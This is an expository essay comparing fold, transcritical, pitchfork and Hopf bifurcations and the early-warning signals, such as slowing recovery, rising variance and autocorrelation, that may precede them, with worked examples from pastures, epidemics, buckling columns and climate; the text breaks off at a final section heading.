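# Which bifurcations give warning: fold, Hopf, transcritical and pitchfork transitions compared

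## Stability, recovery and noise

A bifurcation is a point at which a small change in conditions alters which states of a system are stable. For example, a clear lake turns murky after slightly more fertiliser washes in, or a steady animal population begins to cycle. Four common types are the fold, transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations. Some lead to a sudden jump to a distant state, and others to a gradual change.

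Ecologists and climate scientists have long looked for early-warning signals, which are statistics, such as variance, whose trends they take as signs that a bifurcation is near. Most of this work relies on the observation that a system close to losing its stability recovers slowly from small disturbances, an effect physicists call critical slowing down. The mathematics applies to any dynamical system, meaning anything that changes over time by a definite rule. In *Position*, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) include the brain, epidemics, the economy and the gradient-based methods that train neural networks among their examples.

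### A grazed pasture

In *Stability of Grazing Systems*, Noy-Meir (1975) described the state of a pasture by a single number, V, the quantity of green vegetation per unit area. Its rate of change, dV/dt, is plant growth minus consumption by animals. Growth is slow when there are few leaves to catch the light, fastest at intermediate biomass, and zero once the plants shade one another so heavily that their losses cancel photosynthesis. Consumption rises with V and levels off once there is enough for the animals to eat their fill.

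Noy-Meir drew the growth and consumption curves on one graph. Where they cross, growth equals consumption, so V stays constant and the system is at equilibrium. At some crossings, a little extra vegetation raises consumption above growth, so V falls back and the equilibrium is stable. At others, a small loss of vegetation reduces growth below consumption, so V keeps falling. Noy-Meir called this kind of unstable equilibrium a turning point.

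The stocking rate, the number of animals per unit area, sets the height of the consumption curve. Noy-Meir held it constant within each graph, as if a manager removed animals as fast as they multiplied, and then compared graphs at increasing stocking rates. A control parameter, written μ, is a condition that changes slowly while the state responds to it.

Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013), in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, put numbers to the model. With μ for the maximum grazing rate, one of their versions is

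dV/dt = V(1 − V/10) − μV²/(V² + 1).

At μ = 2, leaving aside bare ground, the two terms balance at three values of V: a lush state at about 7.3, a sparse state at about 0.7, and a turning point at exactly 2. A pasture that starts above 2 settles into the lush state, and one that starts below 2 settles into the sparse state. The turning point therefore separates the two states' basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each state. At μ = 2.6, the lush state has dropped to 5 and the turning point has climbed to about 4.6. They meet and vanish at μ ≈ 2.604, leaving only the sparse state.

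### The ball in the valley

Noy-Meir also compared the pasture to a ball in a container with two hollows, and the picture has become standard. For a state x with dx/dt = f(x), the ball moves on a landscape whose height U(x) satisfies dU/dx = −f(x). Valleys are stable equilibria and hilltops are unstable ones. The ball has no momentum. Sieber and Thompson (2011), in *Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping*, imagine it sliding in thick oil, so its speed depends only on the slope under it and it comes to rest at the bottom without overshooting.

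Changing μ reshapes the landscape. In the pasture, heavier grazing flattens the valley of the lush state and brings the neighbouring hilltop closer, until the two merge, leaving a slope down to the sparse state.

The curvature at the bottom of the valley and the distance to the hilltop are separate quantities. *Prospects for Acoustically Monitoring Ecosystem Tipping Points* (Le Penru, Bury and colleagues, 2025) connects them with two kinds of resilience described by the ecologist C. S. Holling. Engineering resilience is the speed of return after a disturbance, and ecological resilience is the amount of disturbance a system can take without changing its function. Small fluctuations near the bottom mainly reveal the curvature. Sieber and Thompson therefore also wanted estimates of the valley's wider shape, since the chance of a jump cannot be determined from a slow return without knowing the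 size of the basin.

### Recovery rate and eigenvalues

Let x* be a stable equilibrium and y = x − x* a small deviation from it. Near x* the curve f is almost a straight line, and because f(x*) = 0, only its slope matters:

dy/dt ≈ f′(x*)·y = −ky, with k = −f′(x*).

The solution is y(t) = y(0)·exp(−kt). The deviation shrinks by the same fraction in every unit of time, and k is the recovery rate. It equals the curvature of the valley at its lowest point. After a time 1/k, about 37% of the disturbance is left. For the lush state of the pasture the equation gives these values:

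| Grazing rate μ | Lush state | Turning point | Recovery rate k | Time 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | none | 0.78 | 1.3 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.19 | 5.2 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.038 | 26 |

Over this range the vegetation falls by less than half, while the recovery rate falls about twentyfold. Much of the drop in recovery rate comes at the end of the range, between μ = 2.5 and μ = 2.6.

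With several variables, such as plants and a freely breeding herd, a matrix of slopes replaces the single slope f′(x*). Each entry is the effect of one variable on the rate of change of another. An eigenvalue λ of this matrix is a number for which some combination of the variables changes as exp(λt) while keeping its proportions. The equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue has a negative real part. The eigenvalue whose real part is closest to zero is called dominant because its disturbance lasts longest. The recovery rate k is minus that real part. In the one-variable pasture, the only eigenvalue is f′(x*).

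Eigenvalues can also come as a complex pair, −k ± iω. The factor exp(iωt) is a rotation, so the disturbance becomes a damped oscillation with period 2π/ω, and its size shrinks as exp(−kt). Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, work through a case equivalent to thinning the oil around the ball until its momentum matters. If η is the friction and α the curvature of the valley, the eigenvalues are −η/2 ± ½√(η² − 4α). With η = 1 and α = 1, the expression under the root is negative, and the ball repeatedly overshoots the bottom with a period of about 7.3 and a recovery rate of 0.5. With α = 0.1, the root is real, and the ball returns without overshooting. The slower of its two recovery rates is then 0.11.

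### What random disturbance adds

Nobody can push a whole climate and time its return, but weather, fire and chance disturb real systems constantly, and the recovery rate leaves traces in the resulting fluctuations. The simplest model adds random kicks of strength σ to the linear equation. The noise is additive, meaning that the size of the kicks does not depend on the state:

dy = −ky dt + σ dW,

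where dW stands for independent Gaussian kicks with mean zero and variance dt. Mathematicians call this an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process.

Its variance follows from a simple balance. Over a short time dt the pull towards equilibrium multiplies y by 1 − k dt, and the kicks add a variance of σ²dt. If the variance was v before, it is (1 − k dt)²v + σ²dt afterwards, which is v − 2kv dt + σ²dt once one drops the negligible term in dt². When the variance has settled, loss and gain are equal, so 2kv = σ² and

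variance = σ²/(2k).

For the correlation, take two measurements Δt apart. Of the first deviation y, a part y·exp(−kΔt) survives to the second measurement. The kicks in between are independent of y, so they drop out when one multiplies the two deviations and averages. That leaves v·exp(−kΔt), and division by the variance v gives

correlation = exp(−kΔt).

This is the lag-1 autocorrelation if Δt is the interval between successive measurements. Le Penru and colleagues derive the same two formulas by solving the equation and integrating over all past kicks.

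With σ = 1 and measurements one time unit apart, reducing k from 1 to 0.1 raises the variance from 0.5 to 5 and the correlation between successive measurements from 0.37 to 0.90. A slower system wanders further, and each measurement resembles the last one more closely. The correlation also depends a good deal on the measurement interval. With Δt = 0.01, the same change in k raises it only from 0.990 to 0.999, a difference few data sets could resolve.

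In this model, the noise strength σ affects the variance but not the correlation, so rougher weather raises the variance even if the recovery rate has not changed. When the eigenvalues are complex, the correlation oscillates as it decays with Δt. For the ball with η = 1 and α = 1, the formula of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gives a correlation of about −0.16 between measurements half a period apart, so an analyst who expects values between zero and one can misread such a record.

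Both formulas assume that deviations are small enough for the straight-line approximation, an assumption that fails close to a fold. If kicks of strength σ = 0.1 strike the pasture at μ = 2, the typical deviation is 0.10 and the turning point is 5.3 away. At μ = 2.6, the formula gives a typical deviation of 0.36, and the turning point is only 0.44 away. An ordinary run of bad seasons would then push the pasture past the turning point before μ reached 2.604.

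*Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (Thompson and Sieber, 2010) describes how to estimate the recovery rate k from a record, using a procedure that Held and Kleinen proposed in 2004. The procedure subtracts a slowly moving average from the record, then fits each remaining value as a multiple of the previous one within a sliding window. The fitted multiple estimates exp(−kΔt), where Δt is the time between values, so its logarithm gives k. The method requires that the control parameter μ drift much more slowly than the system recovers, and that the system recover much faster in every direction except the critical one. The first condition must fail very near the bifurcation, because k goes to zero there while μ keeps drifting.

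Real vegetation broadly follows the formulas. Smith and Boers (2023), in *Global vegetation resilience linked to water availability and variability*, used satellite records to estimate recovery rates both by fitting exponential recoveries in places that had abruptly lost vegetation and by inferring rates from variance and lag-1 autocorrelation. Both methods found slower recovery in drier regions across most types of land cover, but they agreed less well on the size of the effect. In one satellite record of savannas with a water surplus, the directly fitted rate changed by 0.26 per unit of aridity and the rate inferred from autocorrelation by 0.18; in savannas with a water deficit, the changes were 0.13 and 0.05. The study compared different places with one another, which is an easier test than following one place towards a bifurcation.

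### Local and global bifurcations

A local bifurcation of an equilibrium is a point where the real part of one of the equilibrium's eigenvalues reaches zero. It is called local because one can find it by examining the immediate neighbourhood of the equilibrium. At this point the recovery rate is zero, so in the linear approximation a disturbance no longer dies away. The pasture reaches such a point at μ ≈ 2.604.

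A global bifurcation depends on the wider layout of the possible states. The set of states into which a system settles, called its attractor, may be a single equilibrium, a repeating cycle, or a chaotic attractor, on which the motion never repeats. If a chaotic attractor grows or shifts until it touches the edge of its basin, it stops attracting, and the system moves to some other state. This collision, called a boundary crisis, can happen without any eigenvalue of an equilibrium approaching zero beforehand.

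In *Resonances in a Chaotic Attractor Crisis of the Lorenz Flow* (2017), Tantet, Lucarini and Dijkstra examined a boundary crisis in the Lorenz equations, a three-variable model of a fluid heated from below. The chaotic attractor exists only when the heating parameter exceeds about 24.06. Near that value, states displaced from the attractor returned to it more slowly, but correlations within the chaotic motion did not decay more slowly. A recording of the undisturbed system would therefore have given no warning. This may not hold for every system, because Tantet and colleagues also cite a large climate model in which correlations did decay more slowly before such a crisis.

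Ecological models give similarly mixed results. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, review a food-chain model in which slightly stronger environmental noise wipes out the top predator, with no prior change in the variance of any species. In another of their examples, a chaotic prey population collapses once predation passes a threshold. Its variance falls as the threshold nears, while its lag-1 autocorrelation rises. Global bifurcations may need their own signals. *Early warning signal for interior crises in excitable systems* (2017) proposes one for a related event, the interior crisis, based on the growth of the attractor.

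The fold, transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf bifurcations are all local. As a system approaches any of them, the recovery rate k falls to zero and the variance predicted by the linear formula grows without limit. The linear formula therefore doesn't explain why some of them might give no warning.

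## The four normal forms and the line between gradual and catastrophic change

As a bifurcation nears, the slope that sets the recovery rate shrinks to zero. The terms omitted from the straight-line approximation, such as x² and x³, then determine what happens. A normal form is the simplest equation that keeps the terms that matter. Mathematicians obtain it by moving the bifurcation to μ = 0 and x = 0, choosing convenient units, and dropping terms that become negligible near that point. A pasture and an ocean current can therefore share a normal form, although the equation describes each only near its bifurcation. Below, x′ stands for dx/dt.

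### Where the list came from

The pitchfork is the oldest of the four. Leonhard Euler described it in 1744 when he analysed the buckling of a slender column (Thompson and Sieber, *Predicting Climate Tipping as a Noisy Bifurcation*, 2010). *About Bifurcational Parametric Simplification* (2015) credits Henri Poincaré with introducing the general notion of bifurcation, at the end of the nineteenth century, for changes in the number of equilibria of a system of differential equations. Poincaré also studied the shape of a rotating mass of fluid, and from 1901 he exchanged letters with George Howard Darwin on whether one candidate shape, a pear, was stable (Henri Poincaré Papers, *3-15. George Howard Darwin*).

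Oscillations entered the theory separately. In lectures on wireless telegraphy in 1908, Poincaré demonstrated a stable limit cycle, a closed loop of states that attracts nearby states. Aleksandr Andronov connected such cycles with self-oscillating devices in 1929, according to Ginoux (2015) in *Self-Excited Oscillations*. Andronov's group worked out how a cycle arises from an equilibrium in systems of two variables in the 1930s, and Eberhard Hopf published the analysis for any finite number of variables in 1942, according to *Self-oscillation* (2011). Dercole and Rinaldi (2011), in *Dynamical Systems and Their Bifurcations*, give Andronov priority for the two-variable case. Hopf thought there was hardly anything new in his first theorem.

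René Thom founded catastrophe theory in a 1972 book, aiming to explain how smooth changes in a system's equations can produce discontinuous behaviour. According to *Elementary catastrophes underlying bifurcations of vector fields and PDEs* (2023), the broader theory of bifurcations has since largely absorbed his work. Thom classified the ways in which the valleys and hilltops of a smooth landscape can merge. The simplest is the fold, and the next is the cusp, which matters below for imperfect pitchforks. The Hopf bifurcation does not fit this scheme, because a ball cannot roll downhill for ever around a closed loop. Dercole and Rinaldi complain that people often invoked catastrophe theory improperly, raising expectations it could never satisfy.

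### The fold

The normal form of the fold is

x′ = μ − x².

For positive μ, the system has two equilibria, at x = √μ and x = −√μ. The slope of the right-hand side is −2x, so the upper equilibrium is stable, with recovery rate 2√μ, and the lower one is unstable. As μ falls, the two equilibria approach each other, and at μ = 0 they meet and vanish. For negative μ, x′ is negative everywhere and x falls without limit. In a real system the fall ends at some other attractor, but the normal form does not determine where that attractor is.

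In the grazed pasture, for example, the lush state disappears as grazing increases, so the normal form's μ corresponds to the margin left before the fold, which is 2.604 minus the grazing rate. Between grazing rates of 2.5 and 2.6, this margin shrinks about 24-fold and the recovery rate falls about fivefold, close to the square root of 24, which is 4.9. Since k = 2x in the normal form, the recovery rate falls in proportion to the state x and as the square root of the control parameter μ. Thompson and Sieber doubt that the difference between a square-root and a straight-line decline matters much in climate studies, where researchers usually detect the slowing long before the path visibly curves.

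Even the jump begins slowly. If m is the distance past the fold, then x′ = −(m + x²). The speed near x = 0 is only about m, and integrating the equation gives a total passage time of π/√m, which is about 31 time units for m = 0.01 and about 314 for m = 0.0001. A pasture slightly past its fold could look almost steady for years, although the equilibrium it seems to occupy no longer exists.

### The transcritical bifurcation

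In the transcritical bifurcation, two equilibria cross and exchange stability:

x′ = μx − x² = x(μ − x).

The equilibria are x = 0, which exists at every value of μ, and x = μ. The slope is μ − 2x, so when μ is negative, x = 0 is stable with recovery rate |μ| and x = μ is unstable. They exchange stability when μ becomes positive, and the recovery rate at x = μ is then μ.

The standard model of an infection that leaves no immunity has this form. Let I be the infected share of a population, β the transmission rate and γ the rate at which infected people get well. Then

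I′ = βI(1 − I) − γI = (β − γ)I − βI²,

and setting x = βI and μ = β − γ gives the normal form exactly. While γ exceeds β, every outbreak dies out. Suppose β is 0.5 per day. If γ drops to 0.49, the infection settles at 2% of the population, and if γ drops to 0.45, it settles at 10%. The disease becomes established, but its prevalence grows continuously from zero.

If μ is positive and x starts slightly below zero, x falls without limit. An infected share cannot be negative, so this cannot happen in the epidemic, but it could if x were a temperature or a voltage.

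Reversing the sign of the square gives x′ = μx + x². If x again cannot be negative, this version produces a jump. For negative μ, zero is stable and an unstable equilibrium lies above it at x = |μ|. The unstable equilibrium approaches zero as μ rises, and once μ exceeds 0, any positive x grows without limit.

Both versions occur in one grazing model, a form of Noy-Meir's that Dercole and Rinaldi write as

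x′ = rx(1 − x/K) − apx/(1 + aτx).

Here x is the density of grass, p the number of animals, r the growth rate of sparse grass and K the density at which growth stops. The constant a measures how fast an animal finds sparse grass, and τ is the time it spends on each unit eaten. Near x = 0 the grass grows at rate r − ap, so bare ground becomes unstable once p drops below r/a. If aτK is less than 1, grass then returns gradually from zero. If aτK is 4, it jumps to three quarters of K. In this second case, thick grass survives heavier grazing, up to a fold at about 1.56r/a. Both bare ground and thick grass are stable between r/a and 1.56r/a.

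### The pitchfork

In a pitchfork, a symmetric equilibrium loses stability and two mirror-image equilibria branch off it. The supercritical version is

x′ = μx − x³.

For a column under a weight, x is the sideways deflection and μ is the amount by which the load exceeds the critical load. When μ is negative, the straight column (x = 0) is stable, with recovery rate |μ|. When μ is positive, the straight column is unstable and bows to one side or the other, toward one of two stable equilibria, x = √μ and x = −√μ, each with recovery rate 2μ.

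The deflection grows continuously from zero, but it starts steeply. At μ = 0.0001 it is already 0.01, a hundred times the excess load. An observer who measures the load coarsely could mistake this for a jump.

The subcritical version is

x′ = μx + x³.

The zero state is again stable for negative μ, with the same recovery rate |μ|, but the branches at x = ±√|μ| now exist before the bifurcation and are unstable. They mark the edges of the basin of attraction, which narrows from both sides until it closes at μ = 0. Beyond that point there is no stable state nearby. Thompson and Sieber give the engineering example of thin elastic shells, many of which collapse suddenly instead of bowing as a column would.

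Adding a −x⁵ term can give the system stable states to jump to. In x′ = μx + x³ − x⁵, two outer states are stable at x = ±1 when μ = 0, so the system jumps from 0 to one of them. If μ then decreases, the system stays near that outer state until μ = −0.25, where the state disappears in a fold at x ≈ ±0.71 and the system drops back to zero.

### The Hopf bifurcation

In a Hopf bifurcation an equilibrium loses stability to oscillations. Oscillations of this kind require two variables, which the normal form combines into one complex number z:

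z′ = (μ + iω)z ∓ |z|²z.

The minus sign gives the supercritical version and the plus sign the subcritical one. Writing z = r·exp(iθ), where r is the distance from the equilibrium and θ the angle around it, separates the equation into two:

r′ = μr ∓ r³ and θ′ = ω.

The angle changes at a constant rate, and the distance r from the equilibrium obeys the pitchfork equation, with r ≥ 0. For negative μ, disturbances spiral in towards the equilibrium at recovery rate |μ|.

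In the supercritical case, a stable cycle of radius √μ appears when μ becomes positive. Its period is 2π/ω from the start, while its amplitude grows from zero. Thompson and Sieber's examples are the onset of vibration in machining and the flutter of an aircraft's fins and ailerons. Vibration set off by a gust dies away below a critical airspeed and continues at a steady amplitude above it.

In the subcritical case, an unstable cycle of radius √|μ| surrounds the stable equilibrium and shrinks onto it as μ approaches zero. *Topological Detection of Hopf Bifurcations via Persistent Homology* (Barrios, Echávez and Álvarez, 2026) studies examples of both cases, including a supercritical Hopf bifurcation in a reduced model of the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a chemical mixture that oscillates, and a subcritical one in the Lorenz equations. With Lorenz's usual constants, steady convection loses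 stability at a heating parameter of about 24.74. The chaotic attractor already exists at that value, so the fluid jumps from steady flow to chaos.

In general, the cubic term has a coefficient l₁ in place of ±1, and the sign of l₁ determines whether the Hopf bifurcation is supercritical or subcritical. Dercole and Rinaldi warn that calculating l₁ for a given model is often cumbersome. A stability test based on eigenvalues can't distinguish the two types, because the real part is exactly zero at the bifurcation. The cubic term also has no effect on the slope at the equilibrium, so recovery slows in the same way before both types, and the recovery rate alone can't tell them apart in data.

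### Which bifurcations end in a jump

In the table, the Hopf entries use the equation for the radius, and the transcritical entries assume a quantity that cannot be negative.

| Type | Normal form | State before the bifurcation | Recovery rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | x′ = μ − x² | √μ | 2√μ | Jump |
| Transcritical | x′ = μx − x² | 0 | −μ | Gradual growth to μ |
| Transcritical, sign reversed | x′ = μx + x² | 0 | −μ | Jump |
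| Supercritical pitchfork | x′ = μx − x³ | 0 | −μ | Gradual growth to ±√μ |
| Subcritical pitchfork | x′ = μx + x³ | 0 | −μ | Jump |
| Supercritical Hopf | r′ = μr − r³ | 0 | −μ | Cycle grows to radius √μ |
| Subcritical Hopf | r′ = μr + r³ | 0 | −μ | Jump |

The outcome depends on whether the equilibrium is still stable at μ = 0. There, the supercritical pitchfork becomes x′ = −x³, which pulls deviations back, but more slowly than exponentially. A deviation of 0.1 shrinks only to 0.058 after 100 time units. The subcritical pitchfork becomes x′ = x³, which pushes deviations away. Kuehn (2011), in *A Mathematical Framework for Critical Transitions*, defines a critical transition as a point where a system that is slowly following a stable state departs on a fast path. In a follow-up paper with the same main title, Kuehn proves that this cannot happen at a bifurcation point that is still stable.

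For both the fold and the transcritical bifurcation, the equation at μ = 0 is x′ = −x², so positive deviations shrink back towards zero and negative ones grow. This difference hardly matters at a fold, where any further decrease in μ drives every starting point in the negative direction, but it matters a good deal for classifying the transcritical, on which the literature is divided. Kuehn counts the transcritical as a critical transition because his definition requires only one escape route, though he notes that the nearest state the system can reach is at distance zero. Dercole and Rinaldi call a bifurcation catastrophic if a tiny change in the parameter sends every nearby starting point to a distant state, noncatastrophic if it sends none, and undetermined otherwise. By their definition, the transcritical is undetermined until one knows which signs x can take. This is more useful for epidemics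 and populations, where the change is continuous whenever the state that becomes stable lies next to the old one and on the side the system can reach.

These definitions apply when μ changes extremely slowly. A faster drift can make a continuous bifurcation look like a jump. Suppose that μ rises from −0.5 at a speed of 0.01 in the supercritical pitchfork, with x = 0.01 at the start. Close to zero, x′ ≈ μx, so x shrinks while μ is negative and then takes equally long to grow back. It returns to 0.01 only at μ = 0.5, when the stable states are already at ±0.71, and then moves quickly to one of them. Because x drops to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ on the way, even very weak noise would shorten the delay. Kuehn reviews such delays for the Hopf, pitchfork and transcritical bifurcations. At a fold the delay is smaller and scales as the two-thirds power of the drift speed.

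### Safe, explosive and dangerous

Thompson, Stewart and Ueda proposed a wider classification in *Safe, explosive, and dangerous bifurcations in dissipative dynamical systems* (1994). It covers cycles and chaotic attractors as well as equilibria, and sorts bifurcations by whether the attractor changes continuously or discontinuously during a slow sweep of the control parameter.

At a safe bifurcation, such as the supercritical Hopf, a new attractor grows continuously out of the old one. At a dangerous bifurcation, such as the fold, the subcritical Hopf or the boundary crisis of a chaotic attractor, the old attractor disappears and the system jumps to a remote one. At an explosive bifurcation, such as the interior crisis, the attractor suddenly becomes larger, but the system keeps returning to the region it occupied before.

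A pendulum in thick oil under a constant twisting force b is an example of an explosion. Its angle θ obeys θ′ = b − sin θ. For b below 1, it rests at a fixed angle. At b = 1, this stable equilibrium meets an unstable one in a fold, and for b above 1 the pendulum rotates forever with period 2π/√(b² − 1). At b = 1.01, a turn takes about 44 time units, and the pendulum spends most of that time close to its old resting angle. If b drops below 1 again, it comes to rest near that angle. Close to the bifurcation, the equation is the same as the pasture's, so the normal form of a fold is not enough to establish that the system will end up in a remote state, which depends on where the path leads afterwards.

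Dangerous bifurcations always involve hysteresis, meaning that returning the control parameter to its value just before the jump does not restore the old state. In the grazing model with aτK = 4, the grass collapses at 1.56r/a animals and does not grow back until the number of animals falls below r/a, a cut of more than a third.

The outcome of a dangerous bifurcation can also be hard to predict, even with a perfect model. Thompson and Sieber explain that the bifurcation point often lies exactly on a fractal boundary between the basins of several attractors, so tiny differences in the approach determine which attractor the system reaches. A modeller has to repeat the run from slightly different starts to find the possible outcomes.

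"Safe", "explosive" and "dangerous" are technical terms here. Thompson and Sieber point out that a structural column can break at a safe bifurcation. "Catastrophic" likewise means abrupt, not harmful, so the return of grass to bare ground can be a catastrophic shift and the start of an epidemic can be gradual. Usage also varies between fields. According to *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019), ecologists reserve the term "critical transition" for dangerous bifurcations and call safe and explosive ones regime shifts.

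### Why folds and Hopf bifurcations are generic

Thompson and Sieber's lists include no pitchforks, although the column and the shell are textbook cases of gradual and sudden buckling. The lists contain only generic bifurcations, which are those a system can typically meet when a single control parameter changes. Kuehn notes that the fold and the Hopf are the only generic bifurcations of equilibria.

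Let x′ = f(x, μ). At a fold, f must be zero, because the point is an equilibrium, and the slope of f with respect to x must also be zero. These conditions give two equations in two unknowns, x and μ. Each equation defines a curve in the (x, μ) plane, and the two curves can cross at a definite point, which is the fold. A slight change to the model moves this crossing without removing it.

A transcritical bifurcation requires a third condition, that the slope of f with respect to μ is also zero, because two branches of equilibria cross at the bifurcation. Three equations in two unknowns normally have no solution. A pitchfork requires a fourth condition, that the x² term is absent. An arbitrary model would meet these conditions only by coincidence.

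Transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations arise in many real systems because of a preserved zero state or a symmetry. A closed population with no infected people stays free of infection, whatever the transmission rate, and an extinct species stays extinct. In such systems zero is an equilibrium for every μ, so f has the form x·g(x, μ). The branches x = 0 and g(x, μ) = 0 cross wherever g(0, μ) = 0. This is one equation for one unknown, so the transcritical bifurcation is typical of these systems. The pitchfork is typical of systems with symmetry. If left and right are equivalent, reversing the sign of x must reverse the sign of x′, which rules out constant and x² terms.

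The Hopf bifurcation needs no special structure. Kartofelev (2024), in *Classification of bifurcation in 2-D systems*, groups bifurcations by whether one eigenvalue is zero, as at a fold, transcritical or pitchfork, or a pair equals ±iω, as at a Hopf. Since neither eigenvalue in the Hopf pair is zero, a small change to the equations shifts the equilibrium slightly but cannot destroy it. The real part of the pair still passes through zero at some nearby μ. Adding a constant h to the supercritical normal form moves the equilibrium by roughly h/ω and the bifurcation by roughly 2h²/ω². For h = 0.01 and ω = 1, the critical value of μ changes by only 0.0002.

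### Imperfect pitchforks

The same small constant has a much larger effect on a pitchfork. No real column is perfectly straight, and a slight bend adds a term h that favours one side:

x′ = h + μx − x³.

When h is positive and μ is strongly negative, the only equilibrium is close to x = h/|μ|. As μ increases, this equilibrium moves smoothly upward and approaches √μ, and the column bows further in the direction of its original bend.

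The recovery rate along this branch has an exact minimum. At an equilibrium, μ = x² − h/x, and minus the slope is k = 3x² − μ. Combining the two gives

k = 2x² + h/x.

Setting the derivative 4x − h/x² to zero gives x³ = h/4, and so

k_min = 6(h/4)^(2/3) ≈ 2.38h^(2/3).

The recovery rate is lowest at μ ≈ −1.19h^(2/3), slightly before the point where a perfect column would buckle. For h = 0.01, it falls from about 1 at μ = −1 to 0.11 at μ ≈ −0.055, then rises again. An analyst would see recovery slow ninefold, even though the state remains stable and undergoes no bifurcation.

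A fold still occurs elsewhere, at μ ≈ 1.89h^(2/3), where a second stable state appears on the opposite side together with an unstable one. A column that follows its natural bend never reaches the second stable state. If someone pushes the column across to it and then reduces the load, the column snaps back at the fold.

A small h in the subcritical pitchfork has more serious consequences. In x′ = h + μx + x³, the stable state meets an unstable one in a fold at μ ≈ −1.89h^(2/3), before the perfect structure would fail. Because of the two-thirds power, an imperfection of h = 0.001 brings the collapse forward by 0.019, nineteen times its own size. Thompson and Sieber describe this sensitivity as notorious in thin aerospace shells. As another example, they report that a simplified diagram of the Atlantic's heat- and salt-driven circulation shows a subcritical pitchfork, which more elaborate models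 replace with a fold.

Imperfection can also break the symmetry while preserving the zero state. The equation x′ = μx + bx² − x³, with b positive, has a transcritical bifurcation at μ = 0 and a fold at μ = −b²/4. If x is positive and μ rises through zero, the system jumps from 0 to b. When b is small, so is the jump, and in noisy data it would be hard to tell from gradual growth.

If h as well as μ can vary, the equilibria of h + μx − x³ form a folded surface, which is Thom's cusp. For each positive μ, there are two folds at h = ±0.385μ^(3/2), with two stable states between them. The folds meet and vanish at μ = h = 0. A system that crosses the region between the folds can jump, while one that passes around the cusp point moves smoothly from one sheet to the other. Sieber and Thompson use this to explain a kind of false alarm in climate records. On a path that narrowly misses the fold, the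 autocorrelation rises for a while and the state shifts quickly, although there is no bifurcation. Dercole and Rinaldi conclude that a system that has already jumped can return to its original state without a second jump if both parameters can be controlled to steer it around the cusp.

### Imperfect transcritical bifurcations

The transcritical bifurcation depends on the preserved zero state, and a constant h removes it:

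x′ = h + μx − x².

The upper equilibrium is x = (μ + √(μ² + 4h))/2, and its recovery rate is 2x − μ, or

k = √(μ² + 4h).

For positive h, this has a minimum of 2√h, at μ = 0. In the epidemic, positive h represents a steady trickle of infections from abroad. A few cases are therefore always present, so there is no threshold at which the disease first appears. The number of cases rises smoothly as conditions for transmission improve, and the curve bends most sharply at μ = 0 without forming a corner.

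If h is instead negative, the expression under the root is negative whenever μ lies between −2√|h| and 2√|h|, so there are no equilibria in that range and a fold lies at each end. Suppose x is a fish population and |h| a fixed annual catch. Without fishing, the population declines gradually to zero as its growth rate μ falls to zero. With |h| = 0.01, it declines to 0.1 at μ = 0.2 and then collapses. The other fold, at μ = −0.2, involves negative populations, so it doesn't apply here.

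The table compares how an imperfection of the same size affects the three cases. Its last column shows how far forward the subcritical pitchfork's jump moves.

| h | Slowest recovery, supercritical pitchfork | Slowest recovery, transcritical | Earlier jump, subcritical pitchfork |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.088 |

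A positive h thus limits the slowing before a gradual change, more strongly for the transcritical than for the supercritical pitchfork. At the folds that replace a subcritical pitchfork, or a transcritical bifurcation with negative h, the recovery rate still falls to zero. But in a real record, a recovery rate that has dropped to 0.1 and is still falling could precede either a gradual change or a fold.

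## How slowing and rising variance were derived for each type, 1984 to 2013

In the mid-1980s, two researchers separately worked out the warning signs of a bifurcation. The ecologist Wissel studied how long a system takes to recover from a disturbance, and the physicist Kurt Wiesenfeld studied how a system responds to constant weak noise. Both analyses cover gradual transitions as well as jumps.

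### Return times and noisy precursors

Wissel proved in 1984 that the recovery rate falls to zero at a threshold in any system that obeys continuous differential equations. The proof relies on continuity, as van Nes and Scheffer (2007) explain in *Slow Recovery from Perturbations as a Generic Indicator*. Before the threshold, the equilibrium attracts nearby states. At the threshold, it neither attracts nor repels them, so the recovery rate is zero. Because the rate changes continuously with the control parameter, it must already be small just before the threshold.

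Crossing a threshold can irreversibly damage an ecosystem, so Wissel wanted to locate thresholds in advance by measuring return times under different conditions and extrapolating. Preliminary experiments with harvested populations of rotifers (microscopic water animals) agreed well with the theory.

Continuity guarantees that the recovery rate reaches zero at the bifurcation, but predicting where this happens also requires knowing the shape of the decline. In the normal form of a fold, the rate is 2 at μ = 1 and 1.41 at μ = 0.5. A straight line through those two values reaches zero at μ = −0.71, well past the collapse at μ = 0. Before a transcritical bifurcation, the rate falls in a straight line, from 1 at μ = −1 to 0.5 at μ = −0.5. A square-root curve fitted to those two values would put the threshold at μ = −0.33, too early by a third of the distance from μ = −1 to the true threshold at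 μ = 0.

In 1985, Wiesenfeld studied systems that already oscillate. The power spectrum of a signal shows how much each frequency contributes to its variance, and for a perfectly regular oscillation it consists of sharp lines. *A study of the premonitions of chaos* (Vaidya, Doughty and He, 1992) summarises his finding that a small amount of noise changes this spectrum profoundly near a bifurcation. Wiesenfeld called the changes noisy precursors and, according to *The effect of noise*, described several classes of them. Before a period doubling, where a cycle begins to repeat only every second turn, power typically rises at half the original frequency. Before a Hopf bifurcation of the cycle, a pair of bumps appears. Such a pair can also appear before a period doubling and later merge into one, so an early reading of the spectrum can suggest the wrong type.

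For a noisy equilibrium with one variable and recovery rate k, the linear equation gives a power of σ²/(k² + Ω²) at angular frequency Ω, so the spectrum has a single peak at zero frequency. If k falls tenfold, the peak becomes a hundred times higher and ten times narrower, so the variance, which is proportional to the area under the peak, grows tenfold. Before a Hopf bifurcation, the peak lies near the frequency of the coming oscillation.

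In 1987, Martin and Martienssen tested the amplification on crystals of barium sodium niobate, whose electrical conductivity undergoes a Hopf bifurcation. *The effect of noise* reports that the crystals followed linear theory as long as the applied signal was small.

### From slow recovery to tipping points

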